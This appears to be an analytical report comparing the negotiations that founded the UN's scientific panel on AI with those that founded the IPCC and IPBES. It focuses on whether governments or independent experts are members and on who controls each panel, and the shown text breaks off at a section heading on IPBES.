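# How the founding of the UN scientific panel on AI compares with the founding of the IPCC and IPBES

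## The three panels and how each was negotiated

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the AI panel) is a group of 40 experts who review research on artificial intelligence for the United Nations. The UN General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025. Commentators often compare it to two older bodies that do similar work on the environment: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in Panama City in April 2012. All three tell governments what researchers know about a contested subject. They differ in who belongs to them, who controls their reports, who picks the scientists and how far they may go into policy. Governments argued over these points when they founded the panels.

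All three bodies produce scientific assessments, which are organised expert reviews of what existing research shows on a question that matters for policy. Assessors do no new research. They compare published studies and report where the evidence is strong and where it is weak. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the IPCC to assess the scientific, technical and socio-economic side of climate change "in a comprehensive, objective, and transparent manner", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service on environmental diplomacy. The AI panel has a similar job. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities,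 risks and impacts of AI, through one summary report a year plus shorter thematic briefs.

An assessment does not need a permanent panel. For example, more than 1,360 experts worked on the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment between 2001 and 2005, and the work ended after they published their findings on the state of the world's ecosystems. Governments that want assessments to continue have two main kinds of body to choose from.

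The IPCC and IPBES are both intergovernmental panels, which means that their members are states, represented by delegates. Delegates from all the member states make the panel's decisions in a plenary, while scientists write the reports. When WMO's governing council agreed to create the IPCC, it called the choice of each representative "the sole prerogative of sovereign governments" (WMO, *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, 1988). It advised governments to send people of high rank, to include some who knew the science, and to consider giving the representative expert advisers, which suggests that it did not expect the representatives to be the experts.

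The AI panel is an expert panel, so its 40 members are individuals who serve in their personal capacity. They give their own judgement and take no instructions from a government or an employer. They do not represent national delegations or report to a plenary. The popular description of the panel as an "IPCC for AI" therefore fits its task but not its membership.

### The IPCC, 1987 to 1988

The decisions made in 1987, the year to which some accounts date the IPCC, called for preparations but did not create a panel. In May, WMO's Congress, the meeting of all its member states, passed a resolution on global climate change. In June, WMO's Executive Council and UNEP's Governing Council, the smaller bodies that steered each agency between larger meetings, asked the heads of the two agencies to arrange an intergovernmental mechanism for assessing the science.

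WMO wrote to governments about the planned panel on 25 March 1988, and its Executive Council took the matter up again that June. In the resolution from that session, the Council listed the decisions of 1987 in the preamble and agreed "that an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change should be established". It gave the panel two tasks, to assess the science of climate change and its environmental and socio-economic consequences, and to formulate "realistic response strategies". It also had the panel report to the governing bodies of both agencies. The short resolution does not cover voting, the choice of authors or the approval of reports.

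WMO and UNEP received their instructions in 1987 and founded the IPCC in 1988. The panel held its first plenary in Geneva that November. In December, the General Assembly adopted resolution 43/53, which endorsed what the two agencies had already done.

The Council's stated reasons in 1988 were mostly about timing and coordination. Several countries had recently done their own assessments, national weather services were already becoming involved in studies of climate impacts, and the Council saw an "urgent need" to evaluate how far national and international action could delay climate change. These reasons did not address why governments wanted seats for themselves when they already had a small expert group on greenhouse gases.

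### IPBES, 2005 to 2013

The biodiversity panel took much longer to negotiate, mainly because governments spent five years debating whether they wanted a new body. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Session of the IPBES Plenary* (2013) traces the idea to a conference in Paris in January 2005, where participants proposed consultations on an "International Mechanism of Scientific Expertise on Biodiversity". President Jacques Chirac and the French government backed the proposal. An international steering committee first met in February 2006, commissioned case studies, and sent a paper on "needs and options" to six regional consultations. At its last meeting, in Montpellier in November 2007, the committee stopped short of recommending a new institution and instead invited UNEP's Executive Director and others to call a meeting on the question.

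UNEP then convened three meetings open to governments and other interested groups. The first, in Putrajaya, Malaysia, in November 2008, ended with a chair's summary that recommended further exploration and a study of gaps in the existing links between science and policy. UNEP carried out the study and put it out for review. At the second meeting, in Nairobi in October 2009, most delegates favoured a new mechanism, though the summary recorded differing views. UNEP's Governing Council called for a final meeting. At that meeting, in Busan, South Korea, from 7 to 11 June 2010, governments agreed that an IPBES should be set up and that it should be scientifically independent.

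States had to found the platform themselves, because neither the Busan agreement nor the General Assembly had done so. On 20 December 2010, the Assembly "took note" of the Busan outcome in resolution 65/162 and asked UNEP to convene a plenary meeting to work out the institutional arrangements. In its own history, IPBES cites the UN's Office of Legal Affairs for the view that taking note did not make the platform a UN body.

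Establishing IPBES took two more sessions. Delegates met in Nairobi from 3 to 7 October 2011 to discuss the platform's functions, operating principles and work programme, and how to establish it legally. They met again in Panama City from 16 to 21 April 2012, chose Bonn as the seat of the secretariat, and adopted the resolution that established IPBES as "an independent intergovernmental body". The official names of the meetings are easy to confuse. The 2011 meeting in Nairobi was the first session of a plenary *for* an IPBES that did not yet exist. The first plenary *of* IPBES took place in Bonn from 21 to 26 January 2013, by which time 105 states had joined.

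Bargaining continued in Bonn, where Zakri Abdul Hamid of Malaysia and Robert Watson of the United Kingdom both wanted the chair. The African and Latin American groups disliked a proposal that the two men take turns. After late-night talks, the regions agreed that Zakri would serve for the first three years, with Watson as a vice-chair, and that the next chair would come from the Western group. Delegates also elected a Bureau (the small group that runs a panel between plenaries) and adopted a first budget. They could not agree on admitting observers or on making the European Union a member, and postponed both questions to the next session.

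### The AI panel, 2024 to 2025

Governments committed to creating the AI panel before they negotiated its design. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, whose annex, the Global Digital Compact, committed member states to creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance at which the panel presents its report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, it also grew out of recommendations by an AI advisory body that the Secretary-General had appointed. In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, named Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, as co-facilitators to run the talks and draft the texts. They chaired the first consultation on 17 January 2025, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*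 (2025), which Spain's Foreign Ministry published that day.

A second round with member states followed on 19 February, a day after a session for outside organisations. The co-facilitators then compiled what they had heard in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February. They warned that its wording was not necessarily a proposal for the resolution. The first full text, the "zero draft", came out on 19 March. According to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, delegations read through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, and through the first revision, of 15 May, three times before the end of that month.

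The co-facilitators thought they were nearly done when they issued the second revision on 4 June. In their covering letter (United Nations, 2025), they told delegations that they meant to move to a silence procedure shortly after a consultation on 11 June. Under a silence procedure, a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. No silence procedure began in June. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, reported on 17 June that the G77 and China could not support the draft. This bloc of 134 developing countries, which negotiates jointly at the UN, wanted member states to have the leading role and developing countries to get more help. Global Partners Digital had nearly the opposite complaint, that the second revision already gave states too much say over appointments.

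A third revision came on 24 June and a fourth on 17 July. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called the fourth the "final draft" and placed it under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. New York time the next day.

A fifth revision followed, dated 1 August, and is attached to the page for the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), dated 19 August. At least one delegation probably broke the silence. It is harder to tell which one, because the UN's list of documents, reproduced in the blog post *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), has a letter from the co-facilitators beside each of the first four revisions but none beside the fifth.

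Most of the fourth revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), went into the resolution almost word for word, but two paragraphs changed in substance. In the paragraph on choosing experts, the Assembly added "due consideration to nominations from Member States" and a limit of two members per nationality. In the paragraph on the outcome of the Global Dialogue, it replaced intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration about priorities for AI governance with consultations to agree on "common understandings". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), from a civil-society project that followed the talks, ranks this second change as the most significant. It also notes that the third revision, two months before the adopted text, had gone further than the fourth and provided for a General Assembly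 resolution on AI governance.

This looks like a trade, though nobody involved has described it as one. In its statement at the adoption, the G77 and China recalled that they had pressed for a part in nominations and a clear outcome from the Dialogue (Group of 77, 2025). The text moved towards their position on nominations and away from it on the outcome. The speeches in the transcript of the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025) fit that reading. The United States objected even to the diluted wording on common understandings, calling it unnecessary and at odds with frank discussion. Iran, by contrast, complained that the priorities in a G77 letter, including a plenary through which governments would engage with the panel, had been "largely disregarded". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, called the process "tougher than expected" and the text not entirely satisfactory.

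The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote. That procedure requires only that no state insists on voting, so states can let a resolution pass while dissociating themselves from all or part of it. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution. The United States dissociated itself from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and stated for the record that it regarded the panel as a non-binding scientific process. It did not force a vote on the panel, although the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that at the same meeting the United States forced one on an unrelated text about the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it.

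The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft of resolution 79/325, according to the UN General Assembly's catalogue entry for it, dated 18 August 2025. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* (2025) wrongly states that the United States sponsored the resolution and that 123 countries co-sponsored it. The commentary almost certainly confuses it with resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The United States led that resolution with the backing of more than 120 other states, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), and is listed among the sponsors on the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. The error matters because it presents the United States as the panel's sponsor when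 it was a reluctant participant. When the Assembly appointed the 40 members in 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and registered its "strong objection" to the panel as constituted, according to a United Nations press report.

### The three foundings side by side

| | IPCC | IPBES | AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Governing bodies of WMO and UNEP | Special meetings under UNEP, then a plenary of interested states | Informal consultations of the UN General Assembly in New York |
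| Duration | About a year and a half, from the decisions of mid-1987 to the first plenary in November 1988 | Just over seven years from the Paris conference to Panama; 22 months from Busan to Panama | Seven months from first consultation to adoption; eleven from the Global Digital Compact |
| States taking part | Council members of the two agencies in the decision; in the panel, governments that sent a representative | States that chose to attend; 105 had joined by January 2013 | Open to all 193 UN member states, 134 of them negotiating as the G77 and China |
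| Founding instrument | WMO Executive Council resolution of 1988, acting with UNEP; General Assembly endorsement in resolution 43/53 | Resolution of the participating states, Panama City, April 2012 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 26 August 2025 |

Counted from the first proposal, IPBES took several times as long to set up as the AI panel. Most of that time was spent debating whether a new body was needed, a question the Global Digital Compact had settled for AI before the co-facilitators first met. Getting from the agreement in principle to the founding text took 22 months for IPBES and 11 for the AI panel, a narrower gap.

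Where each panel was negotiated and who would sit on it also affected how much governments had to settle at the start. The states that founded IPBES were going to sit in it, so they could wait until the next session to debate the rules on observers. Similarly, WMO's council could adopt a brief text because government representatives would meet in the IPCC's plenary. Governments have no seats on the AI panel, so they had to put anything they wanted to decide about its membership or reports in the resolution, or wait until the General Assembly reopened the terms. The Assembly may do so at a review of the Global Digital Compact in its eighty-second session, which starts in September 2027. The need to settle these matters in the resolution probably helps explain why a four-page text went through a zero draft and five revisions.

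## Whether governments or experts are the members

When governments became members of the IPCC in 1988, a small group of experts was already advising WMO and UNEP on greenhouse gases. The events that led governments to replace this group began at a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, which the two agencies held with the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. The scientists at Villach came mostly from developed countries and spoke only for themselves. They concluded that the world would warm more in the first half of the twenty-first century than it ever had in human history, and they urged scientists and policymakers to start studying possible responses together.

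Mostafa Tolba, the director of UNEP, thought it was time for a climate treaty. He had just helped to negotiate the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and hoped to repeat that success. He began talks with WMO and ICSU about a convention and wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to press the United States to act. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, traces two responses to Tolba's campaign. The first was the expert group, which the sponsors of Villach set up within a year, and the second was the IPCC.

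### The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases

UNEP, WMO and ICSU created the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG) in July 1986 and nominated two experts each. The six had excellent reputations, and one, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later became the IPCC's first chairman. Agrawala attributes the group's failure to haste, saying that in the excitement after the Villach conference, the three organisations gave little thought to how the group would work.

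The group's audience was too narrow. One close observer compared the members to private consultants working for the heads of the three organisations. The group had no duty to report even to its sponsors' governing bodies, so the officials who would later have to carry out climate policies had little idea what it was doing and no say in its priorities. Nobody had defined which questions it should cover. It also had no budget, and Bolin later recalled feeling ambivalent about a group with "no money and no muscle".

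Another member, Gordon Goodman, eventually persuaded the Rockefeller Brothers Fund to pay for two linked workshops, at Villach in September 1987 and at Bellagio, Italy, that November. The Bellagio workshop proposed that policymakers limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and cap sea-level rise at between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. Agrawala criticises this episode because many of the AGGG's members were too busy to have much control over workshops held in the group's name. Agrawala also argues that how much warming a society should tolerate is a value judgement that scientists were not qualified to make.

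None of these faults is unique to expert panels. The sponsors could have given the AGGG a budget, terms of reference and an obligation to report to governments without giving governments seats. Agrawala's stronger argument is that scientists who represented only themselves could not create a coalition of governments by issuing recommendations, however good their evidence. The science of climate change in 1985 was probably at least as solid as the science of ozone depletion had been when states signed the Vienna Convention, but a coalition of influential governments had already wanted an ozone treaty. No such coalition existed for climate, where a serious response might mean rebuilding the energy sector of most economies.

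### The compromise in Washington

The United States was best placed to decide what came next because it emitted the most greenhouse gases, had done the most climate assessments of its own and paid the largest share of the UN's budget. But its agencies disagreed about the problem. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had warned of potentially catastrophic change in an assessment, while the National Research Council, an adviser to the government, had recommended waiting for better evidence.

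In 1986 the agencies discussed Tolba's letter in a joint body, the National Climate Program Policy Board. Most opposed immediate talks on a convention. The Department of Energy argued that the Villach report could not justify a convention because it was "not prepared by government officials". Agrawala suspects rivalry also played a part. The department had been running its own climate assessment, which competed with the Villach workshops for many of the same scientists. Its officials had tried to promote that assessment at Villach, with little success.

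The Reagan White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and did not justify expensive policies. The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments to take part in an international assessment first, to settle the disputed science.

The agencies compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. They could agree on it because they expected different things from it. For the Department of Energy, it meant that officially chosen experts would be involved in any future assessment. The White House could put off action during the study. The EPA and the State Department got other countries' governments involved, which made a later convention more likely.

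The United States passed its recommendation to WMO and influenced the mid-1987 resolutions of WMO's Congress and Executive Council. Officials then worked out the details, mostly in Washington. One early proposal, for an "Intergovernmental Panel on the Assessment of Climate Change", came from a group that included Alan Hecht of the National Climate Program Office and Bo Döös, a Swedish meteorologist. Döös modelled the panel on an intergovernmental one that had worked on an international weather experiment in the 1970s. A later draft gave seats to countries "making major contributions" and to an adequate number from every region, with international organisations as observers. The United States never formally submitted the proposal, partly because its representative at WMO resisted the idea. WMO therefore took it up with UNEP, and governments received a slightly modified version by letter in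 March 1988.

Some participants have told the story in a different order. Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist who attended the 1987 workshops, wrote in 1989 that the recommendations of a large conference in Toronto in June 1988 were based on the Bellagio report, and that the conference then gave impetus to the IPCC. The conference's declaration went further than anything governments had agreed, calling for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions from 1988 levels by 2005.

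The dates rule out this explanation. The US agencies were already discussing the matter in 1986. WMO's Executive Council asked for an intergovernmental mechanism in early June 1987, about five months before Bellagio and a year before Toronto. *Origin and Design* (2022), a later history, dates the resolution to May, which is earlier still. WMO had already used the panel's final name in its letter three months before the Toronto conference opened. Agrawala accepts that the workshops and the conference may have made governments more interested in the panel once it existed.

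### Control, delay, Tolba and trust

*Origin and Design* treats US politics as decisive and gives most weight to control. In 1988 states had no political body in which to negotiate climate policy, so they were likely to discuss it wherever they met to assess the science. An intergovernmental panel gave the United States a place in that discussion. The United States also obtained the chair of the IPCC's working group on response strategies and reportedly used it to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that nothing further was urgent. This is good evidence of how the United States used the panel, but weaker evidence of what the agencies intended two years earlier, when two of them wanted a convention.

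Delay was clearly part of the appeal for the White House, but it cannot explain why governments became members, because a new assessment by independent scientists would also have taken time.

The wish to limit Tolba's influence explains the choice of sponsors better than the choice of members. WMO was the obvious body to run a climate assessment but lacked expertise in policy responses, so the United States needed UNEP too. The United States had reservations about Tolba, UNEP's head, who had alienated some of its Latin American allies during the ozone negotiations, and joint sponsorship with WMO was a way to constrain him. Agrawala reports, second-hand, that WMO had the same aim. The effort only partly succeeded. At the IPCC's first plenary in November 1988, Tolba proposed dividing the work among three groups on science, impacts and responses, and most delegations backed the idea.

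Bolin also wanted governments involved because many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which "their scientists and policymakers have not participated". He gave this reason in the mid-1980s, when the American climate scientist Stephen Schneider asked him whether yet another assessment was worth the effort. It helps explain why an intergovernmental panel was attractive outside Washington. Villach and the AGGG had drawn on a small circle of scientists, and governments about to be told that their energy policies were dangerous had reason to ask who had reached that conclusion.

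But Bolin's concern does not seem to have driven the US proposal. The accounts of the inter-agency talks describe American disagreements, and an expert panel with members from every region would have answered part of the complaint. Agrawala gives more practical reasons why other governments supported the proposal, including US influence in both agencies and the high economic stakes. Governments had also just negotiated over ozone. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba in those negotiations, said that politics had caught up with ozone, whereas "climate change was born in politics".

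The Department of Energy's objection best explains the word "intergovernmental", because it was the only one of these concerns that an independent panel could not have addressed at all. The administration as a whole plausibly wanted control. The evidence for both conclusions is thin. Agrawala describes much of the design work as "shrouded in mystery" and relies on a 1995 history for the agencies' positions. Hecht, who co-wrote that history, had helped to draft one of the proposals.

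### The three forms on offer at Busan

The IPCC had existed for two decades by the time governments negotiated IPBES, and it was the obvious model, but participants in the 2007 regional consultations also considered other forms. Asian participants agreed on an independent intergovernmental panel with a part set aside for other interested groups, Pacific participants supported a body driven by civil society, and Europeans discussed a "network of networks".

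Three options remained when delegates from 85 countries met in Busan in June 2010, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 June 2010* (2010):

- an intergovernmental body, separate from existing international organisations but linked to one or more of them;
- a mixed body with governmental and non-governmental members, also separate but linked;
- an intergovernmental body set up as a subsidiary of an existing intergovernmental organisation.

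Delegates reviewed the options on the Tuesday. By Thursday "a large number" supported an independent intergovernmental body, and Robert Watson, a vice-chair of the meeting, suggested a version of the first option as the starting text. The Bulletin does not name these delegates or record anyone speaking for the mixed body, so a country-by-country comparison with later disputes is not possible. It does show where countries stood on creating a platform at all. The European Union, the African Group, South Korea and Norway were in favour. The United States said it could not decide until the scope and structure were clearer, and China and Colombia were similarly cautious about the options for a new platform.

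Norway wanted a "common voice" for biodiversity like the one the IPCC provided for climate. Japan supported a new platform but doubted that the IPCC was a good model, because biodiversity loss varies far more from region to region. Japan's objection could have led to a looser or more mixed body, but delegates left governments in charge and responded to regional variation by arguing about which regional assessments the platform should do.

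Non-governmental groups kept a smaller role. Most delegates wanted a plenary open to all states and to any organisations and interested groups it invited, but only states would vote. The scientific organisations present, including ICSU, focused on who would run the platform day to day, and asked for a single bureau whose members would meet strict technical criteria. Brazil, India, Mexico and several others preferred two bodies, an executive board and a scientific panel.

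Both sides had by then accepted a body made up of states, and the sharper dispute was over how much initiative its scientists would have. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States wanted the platform to assess "emerging" issues. Brazil, China, Iran and Indonesia objected, and Brazil argued that identifying such issues was a policy decision for the plenary. When Brazil insisted that new topics come from governments and the bodies of environmental treaties, Ghana suspected a delaying tactic. Delegates settled on Colombia's proposal that scientists identify new topics and the plenary decide on them.

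Cuba and Nicaragua still objected on the Friday evening, when Watson asked delegates to approve the text calling for "an intergovernmental science-policy platform". The meeting adopted the text after Watson promised to note their objections in the report. The Bulletin's account of the exchange gives no reasons for the objections. The two governments may have disliked the intergovernmental form, the idea of a new body or the way the meeting was handling the decision, so their objections are not evidence that they supported an expert panel.

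### The AI panel and government guidance

The Global Digital Compact had promised an "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI", whereas the IPCC and IPBES both have "intergovernmental" in their names. *Origin and Design* points out that in this field "international" usually refers to an assessment by scientists from several countries, not one with states as members. The name therefore favoured an expert panel before negotiations on the panel began, but it did not settle how governments would deal with the experts.

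Governments largely agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies and UN agencies. They disagreed about whether it should be independent of governments, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, represented the G77 and China in UN negotiations on AI. In Oweke's account, the bloc wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel.

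The Group of 77 and China began by asking for much more than a tenuous link. On 19 February 2025 the bloc called for a governance model "akin to the IPCC". Under its plan, government representatives would make up the plenary and member states would elect the bureau. Independent experts would staff the working groups, after a nomination and review process like the IPCC's. If the General Assembly had accepted this plan, the AI panel would effectively have been an intergovernmental panel.

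Nine days later, the co-facilitators left the plenary out of the United Nations elements paper and described a panel of independent experts, with a committee to oversee their selection. On 14 March the Group of 77 and China repeated the demand for government representatives in a plenary and "strongly" rejected the selection committee as unnecessary. The bloc argued that the panel needed several tiers, with defined roles for states and scientists, to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. It also wanted equitable geographical representation at every level. Bolin had made a similar argument to Schneider forty years earlier, but now the developing countries were making it themselves.

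The co-facilitators then tried several arrangements in between. The zero draft of 19 March proposed a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 members elected by the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The experts would control the panel's outputs, and the advisory committee would contribute to them. States could therefore vote on who advised the experts, but they would have no seats from which to instruct them. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a stronger second body, an Advisory Council that would approve the final report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus.

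The first revision, of 15 May, came closest to what the bloc wanted. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year. The panel would report its progress to the plenary, which would discuss the work and "provide input". The plenary would also elect half of a 20-member committee to appoint the experts. Governments still would not have been members of the panel, and CADE's summary describes no power for them over its findings, but they would have had a permanent body to deal with the panel.

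The first revision also appealed to some people who wanted less state control. Global Partners Digital considered the draft's appointment committee an important improvement, though the group later criticised the second revision. The first revision gave the bloc a plenary and civil society a selection process somewhat independent of governments.

The second revision, of 4 June, removed both the plenary and the appointment committee, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). It replaced the plenary with a yearly dialogue in the General Assembly, at which the panel would give an update on its work and "hear views". The final UN resolution allows up to two such dialogues a year, between the Assembly and the panel's co-chairs. Governments can question and criticise the panel there, but the resolution gives them no means of directing it.

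Oweke's "tenuous link" fits the later stages of this negotiation better than the start. Even so, the Group of 77 and China still raised the idea of a larger role at the adoption in August. They joined the consensus but recalled that they had sought continuity for the panel and the Dialogue "under a strong intergovernmental framework".

Public statements by industrialised countries support the substance of Oweke's account, though in milder language. According to the United Nations press report, the European Union said at the adoption that it had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence. When the Assembly appointed the 40 experts on 12 February 2026, the EU and more than a dozen other countries, including Australia, Canada, Norway and South Korea, jointly called on the experts to uphold the panel's independence, which they described as essential to its legitimacy (United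 Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The United Kingdom urged the members to "agree between themselves" how to write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. In the IPCC and IPBES, governments decide such rules in the plenary.

In these statements, no country opposed every channel between governments and the panel, and the same countries accepted the dialogues in the General Assembly. The phrase "fervently opposed" comes from someone who negotiated for the other side. The disagreement was probably about any channel that would give governments power.

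Delegations still differed in tone at the Assembly's dialogue with the co-chairs on 19 June 2026. The European Union thanked the co-chairs for taking the time to brief member states. India aligned itself with the G77 and China, and its ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), stressed in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* that the panel's work had to remain "firmly anchored in the mandate agreed by Member States". States had written that mandate and could be expected to hold the panel to it.

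The United States did not side with either government or expert membership. In February 2026 it objected to the panel "as currently constituted", citing sovereignty and an overreach of the UN's mandate. Giving governments seats would not have resolved those objections. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, while 117 states voted in favour. The United States objected to the UN doing the work, so its position cannot count as support for experts over governments.

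In its separate statements, China said little about the panel's form. In September 2025, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called the resolution a significant step forward in global AI governance (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). At the appointment vote, China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The G77 and China had jointly asked for a plenary, but it is unclear how much China itself wanted one.

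The AI panel is an expert body without most of the AGGG's defects. The resolution defines the panel's subject as the non-military opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel must present a report every year at the Global Dialogue, and its audience is the whole UN membership. It shares the AGGG's funding problem to a lesser degree. The founding text gives it no budget of its own, but the Assembly told the Secretary-General to find secretariat support "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions.

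### How the line-ups changed

In 1987 the main advocate of government membership in what became the IPCC was the United States, which had the most climate expertise and one of the largest economic stakes in the outcome. Developing countries barely appear in accounts of the design, except as countries whose trust Bolin wanted to win. By 2010 government membership had broad support, and countries at the Busan meeting on IPBES instead disagreed about how closely governments should control the agenda. Brazil, China and Iran wanted tighter control than the United States and most of its allies did. In 2025 developing countries asked for government seats on the AI panel and most industrialised countries resisted, while the United States rejected the panel altogether.

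The Department of Energy in 1986 and the G77 and China in 2025 both wanted official representatives to take part because they faced assessments by experts they had not chosen, whose conclusions might affect them. The department had lost the competition for scientists to Villach. The developing countries had reason to fear that the leading AI experts would come from a few rich countries and their companies. This would also explain why the United States had less use for a seat in 2025, when its own companies were doing much of the leading AI research, although its stated objection to the UN's role is explanation enough.

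The theory does not explain why the European Union supported an intergovernmental platform for biodiversity but later put independence from governments first for AI. Experience with the older panels may have contributed. Oweke notes that IPCC assessments take six or seven years and that agreeing on the text has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A panel that has to report on AI every year could not work at that pace, which is a reason to avoid an IPCC-style approval process. It is a weaker reason to refuse the Plenary on AI in the first revision, because the Plenary would have discussed the panel's work without approving its reports.

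### The chemicals panel

Governments were still creating intergovernmental panels in 2025, which makes speed and disillusionment with older panels less convincing explanations. In June, in Punta del Este, Uruguay, they founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution, whose members are states. That same month, the co-facilitators in New York removed the Plenary on AI from their draft. The chemicals negotiators were well aware of the IPCC's slow procedures, and powerful companies also had an interest in their panel's findings.

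The most obvious difference was in the negotiators' instructions. When the UN Environment Assembly, in which all UN member states oversee UNEP, called for the chemicals panel in March 2022, it said the panel should be an independent intergovernmental body. Delegates to the working group that followed could argue about how the panel would operate, but governments had already agreed that they would be members. A country that wanted an expert panel would have had to reopen that decision. In the New York talks on the AI panel, the G77 and China had to argue against the more natural reading of the mandate, and they had seven months rather than the three years available for the chemicals talks.

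The two subjects also differed in their existing institutions. Environment ministries already met regularly under treaties on hazardous waste, pesticides, persistent pollutants and mercury. They were used to scientific bodies that answered to governments, and they had a recent model in IPBES. AI had no comparable set of global treaties, and the diplomats who negotiated its panel worked in the General Assembly, which deals with every subject and has no permanent body for AI. An intergovernmental AI panel would have needed a new plenary or something like the subsidiary body in the first revision.

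The chemicals case makes it unlikely that governments had simply lost faith in the IPCC's form by 2025. It can't be used to separate the effect of the mandate from that of the forum, because both differed between the chemicals and AI panels. The Environment Assembly asked for the kind of panel that environment ministries already knew, while the Global Digital Compact was negotiated in New York by people who were not used to that model.

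## Legal status, governing body and lifespan

Institutional control of a panel consists of five powers: to take its decisions, write its rules of procedure, direct its secretariat (the staff who organise meetings, prepare documents and keep the accounts), allocate its money, and end or renew the panel. Having seats is only one way to exercise control. A government without a seat may still help decide who supplies the staff or whether the panel continues, and a member government may not get the decisions it wants in the plenary.

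In the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary came to hold most of these powers. The AI panel has no plenary, so the Secretary-General, the General Assembly and the panel's own members share them. The founding resolution does not specify who should write the rules.

### The IPCC and its parent agencies

WMO's 1988 resolution had only one clause on control of the IPCC, which required the panel to report on its activities to the governing bodies of WMO and UNEP. The resolution contains no end date, budget or rules of procedure, so the two agencies could have kept all five powers.

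According to the IPCC's (2007) summary of its mandates, WMO's Executive Council asked the panel in 1989 for an interim report by September 1990, in time for a world climate conference that November. The agencies had evidently not assumed that the panel was permanent, because in 1990 UNEP's Governing Council asked its Executive Director to arrange with WMO for the panel's "continuation". The Council made this conditional on the panel serving the negotiators of the new climate convention and making it easier for developing countries to take part, for example by avoiding meetings that were scattered over many places or held on the same dates.

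WMO's Congress endorsed the IPCC's continuation in 1991. The last item in the panel's terms of reference allowed WMO's Executive Council to give it any further tasks the Council chose. In 1992 the Council used this item to add work on methods for counting each country's greenhouse gas emissions, among other things.

The agencies gave fewer instructions as the decade went on. In 1998 the Executive Council endorsed the work that the panel had already chosen, along with whatever else the panel might decide "from time to time". According to the IPCC (2018), the agencies' decisions effectively make up its terms of reference, but the panel has decided its own structure, principles and work programme, which the agencies have then endorsed or noted. Agrawala (1997) observed that WMO and UNEP played an increasingly marginal part in the panel's design after 1988. Bolin and the US delegates had more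 influence, as did outside critics such as oil-exporting countries.

The plenary took over the powers that the agencies gave up. Government representatives meet in the plenary at the start of each assessment cycle to set the agenda, and they decide the rules of procedure. On Tolba's instructions, the panel created a small bureau at its first session in 1988 to coordinate the work. Governments had agreed before the session who would hold the other important posts. The United Kingdom chaired the working group on science, the Soviet Union the one on impacts and the United States the one on responses.

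A secretariat can shape a new panel while its governing body is still working out its own role. N. Sundararaman, a scientist from the US Federal Aviation Administration on loan to WMO, became the IPCC's Secretary in May 1988, six months before governments first met. He had helped to draft the 1987 resolution that called for an intergovernmental mechanism. According to Agrawala, he also reportedly urged former colleagues in the US agencies to have the panel cover impacts and responses as well as climate science, as it eventually did.

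### IPBES and the United Nations

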